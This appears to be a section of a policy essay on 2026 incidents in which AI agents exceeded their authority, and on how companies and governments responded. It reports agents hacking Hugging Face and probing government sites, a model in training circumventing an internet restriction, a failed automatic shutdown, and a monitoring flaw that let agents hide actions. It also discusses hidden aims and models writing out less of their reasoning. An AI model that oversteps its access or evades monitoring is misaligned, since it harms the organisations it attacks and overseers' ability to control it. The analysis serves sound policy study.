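### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 a series of incidents put pressure on companies to look for misalignment. In the best known, OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running an internal test that encouraged its models to attempt advanced attacks, and the agent went beyond the test when it attacked Hugging Face.

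OpenAI disclosed more incidents on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company's agents had been searching US government websites over the summer and had done things nobody asked them to do. In one case, agents found developers' keys to education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

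The incident on 20 September was smaller but more instructive. An OpenAI model in training, trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot for help. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run.

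Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and one notice may cover several of them, so the number is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

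These incidents count as misalignment, because nobody intended what the agents did, but they aren't clear examples of hidden aims. The model that consulted the chatbot was still trying to do its assigned task, but by a method it wasn't allowed to use. An employee who breaks into a filing cabinet to finish a report on time is a serious problem, but a different one from an employee who secretly works for somebody else.

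The incidents also looked like something the authorities already understood. An agent that enters a company's computers without permission has done what a hacker does, so cybersecurity staff know how to respond and journalists can explain it in a sentence. But if an agent subtly weakened its developer's safety research, there would be no visible incident.

### What people did about it

The first responses came within days. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. Exame reported that the second pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from the incident on 20 September rather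 than the announcement on the 25th.

Late in September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Many of Wei Dai's readers doubted that leaders would wait when they could see a problem, but in this case a large company held back a product because of a failure it had found itself.

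Officials acted too. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm, Baker Botts, expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives.

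On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models in training and in use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.

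A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027.

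The accord came only 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Congress took more than seven years to pass a law against AI-made sexual imagery. The comparison makes the 2026 response look better than it was, because a short voluntary accord is much easier to produce than a statute, but the response was clearly attentive. Anyone who expected governments and companies to ignore misaligned AI until a catastrophe should now be less sure.

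### Containing agents or understanding them

For someone deciding whether to look for hidden aims, the purpose of the activity matters more than the amount. The responses can be sorted by what they mainly do.

| Response in 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, July and September | Containment |
| Bill for emergency shutdowns, 23 July | Containment |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in late September | Containment |
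| OpenAI's repairs to its training systems, September and October | Security |
| Hawley's inquiry and the FTC investigation, September onwards | Audit, after the event |
| White House accord, 29 September, with deadlines from December | Audit, with some monitoring |

None of them is mainly research into AI systems' goals. The list is probably somewhat unfair to the companies, because they announce pauses but seldom announce that existing research has continued. Anthropic published its study of automated alignment research that same summer. OpenAI may also have to do some alignment research before it can release a successor to the model it shelved. Still, the new effort the incidents prompted went overwhelmingly into keeping agents within their limits and checking that those limits work.

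Containment is a sensible first step. An agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a hospital, whether it has a hidden aim or has misunderstood its task. AI control researchers make the same argument.

The drawback is that containment has to keep improving as models do. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI considers its protections good enough for now but admits that future models may find other gaps. Using agents to find those gaps works well if they report everything they find, but an agent with a hidden aim would have a reason to leave a gap unreported.

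METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control, carried out a pilot outside review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The review shows that independent audits can be very useful, but that much depends on whether anyone checks the fixes.

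The accord comes closest to addressing models' aims when it commits companies to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". But the stated purpose is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, and the areas it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could confirm that a company's alarms go off when an agent starts hacking, but nobody has yet invented a test that would confirm the agent has no hidden aims.

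The shutdown bill shows how a response to a visible incident can miss the danger behind it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the breach that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. This gap is significant because a misaligned model could do damage before its release. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of its sponsors wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

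Effort of this kind makes the total for misalignment a bad guide to how neglected each part of it is. Suppose 500 people start working on containing agents and 20 more start looking for hidden aims. Misalignment has gained 520 people and looks far less neglected. But if only 50 people were looking for hidden aims before, there are now 70, and on the logarithmic assumption one more person there is still worth about 70% as much as before.

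### Is the deeper problem getting easier to see?

Shah's forecast depends on people noticing deception early. He expected this to get easier because he thought more powerful AI systems would use concepts closer to human ones, which researchers would find easier to understand. In December 2026 Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits of AI developers, told AP the opposite about current models: "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." AP also reported that advocates were concerned that models were doing more work on their own while revealing less of their internal reasoning.

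These two claims don't quite contradict each other. Shah was talking about the concepts inside a neural network, which researchers might learn to read with better tools. Purser worries that people can't follow what the models are doing well enough to oversee them. But much of today's monitoring relies on the reasoning models write out. If models write less of it, or write reasoning that doesn't match what they do, developers will see fewer early signs of deception just as deception becomes more dangerous.

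Another reason for doubt is that companies can drop their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect from the argument about competition, and it happened even though Anthropic's founders were worried about AI catastrophe from the start.

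OpenAI's pauses later in the year are weak evidence for the other side. They lasted days or weeks, and each followed an embarrassing incident whose cause engineers could identify and fix. Anthropic's old pledge covered a harder case, in which a company might have to stop for months or years because nobody knew how to make the next model safe. The heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, which suggests that they would find it easier to stop if everyone did. But Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

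Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at a Berlin think tank, foresaw some of this in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025). He predicted a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, perhaps after an AI agent almost managed to copy itself outside its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face came 16 months later. Fox also warned that companies would use the years before that moment to make themselves hard to restrain, by becoming essential to the economy and national security. Banks did something similar before the financial crisis. A Citigroup employee warned executives about risky mortgages in 2007, after more than a year of raising the alarm internally, but they did nothing.

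He proposed spending much more on alignment research before the wake-up moment, since research needs less public support than regulation does. He estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on such research, or about 0.3% of what venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024. That limit is generous, as the estimates he started from add up to only $276 million. The wake-up moment has now arrived, and apart from Britain's new funding, most of what governments have announced since is about controls, audits and investigations.

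The forecast that mainstream actors would ignore misalignment has therefore been wrong about misaligned models that break into other people's computers. Those actors responded within weeks, although the protections may not last and none is yet federal law. The forecast is untested for models with hidden aims. Testing it would require a profitable model that has harmed nobody and passes its evaluations, but in which a few researchers find ambiguous signs of a hidden aim. To prove the forecast wrong, the developer would have to delay the model while competitors released theirs, and officials would have to support the delay even though nobody had been harmed. No incident that companies disclosed in 2026 put a developer or officials in that position.
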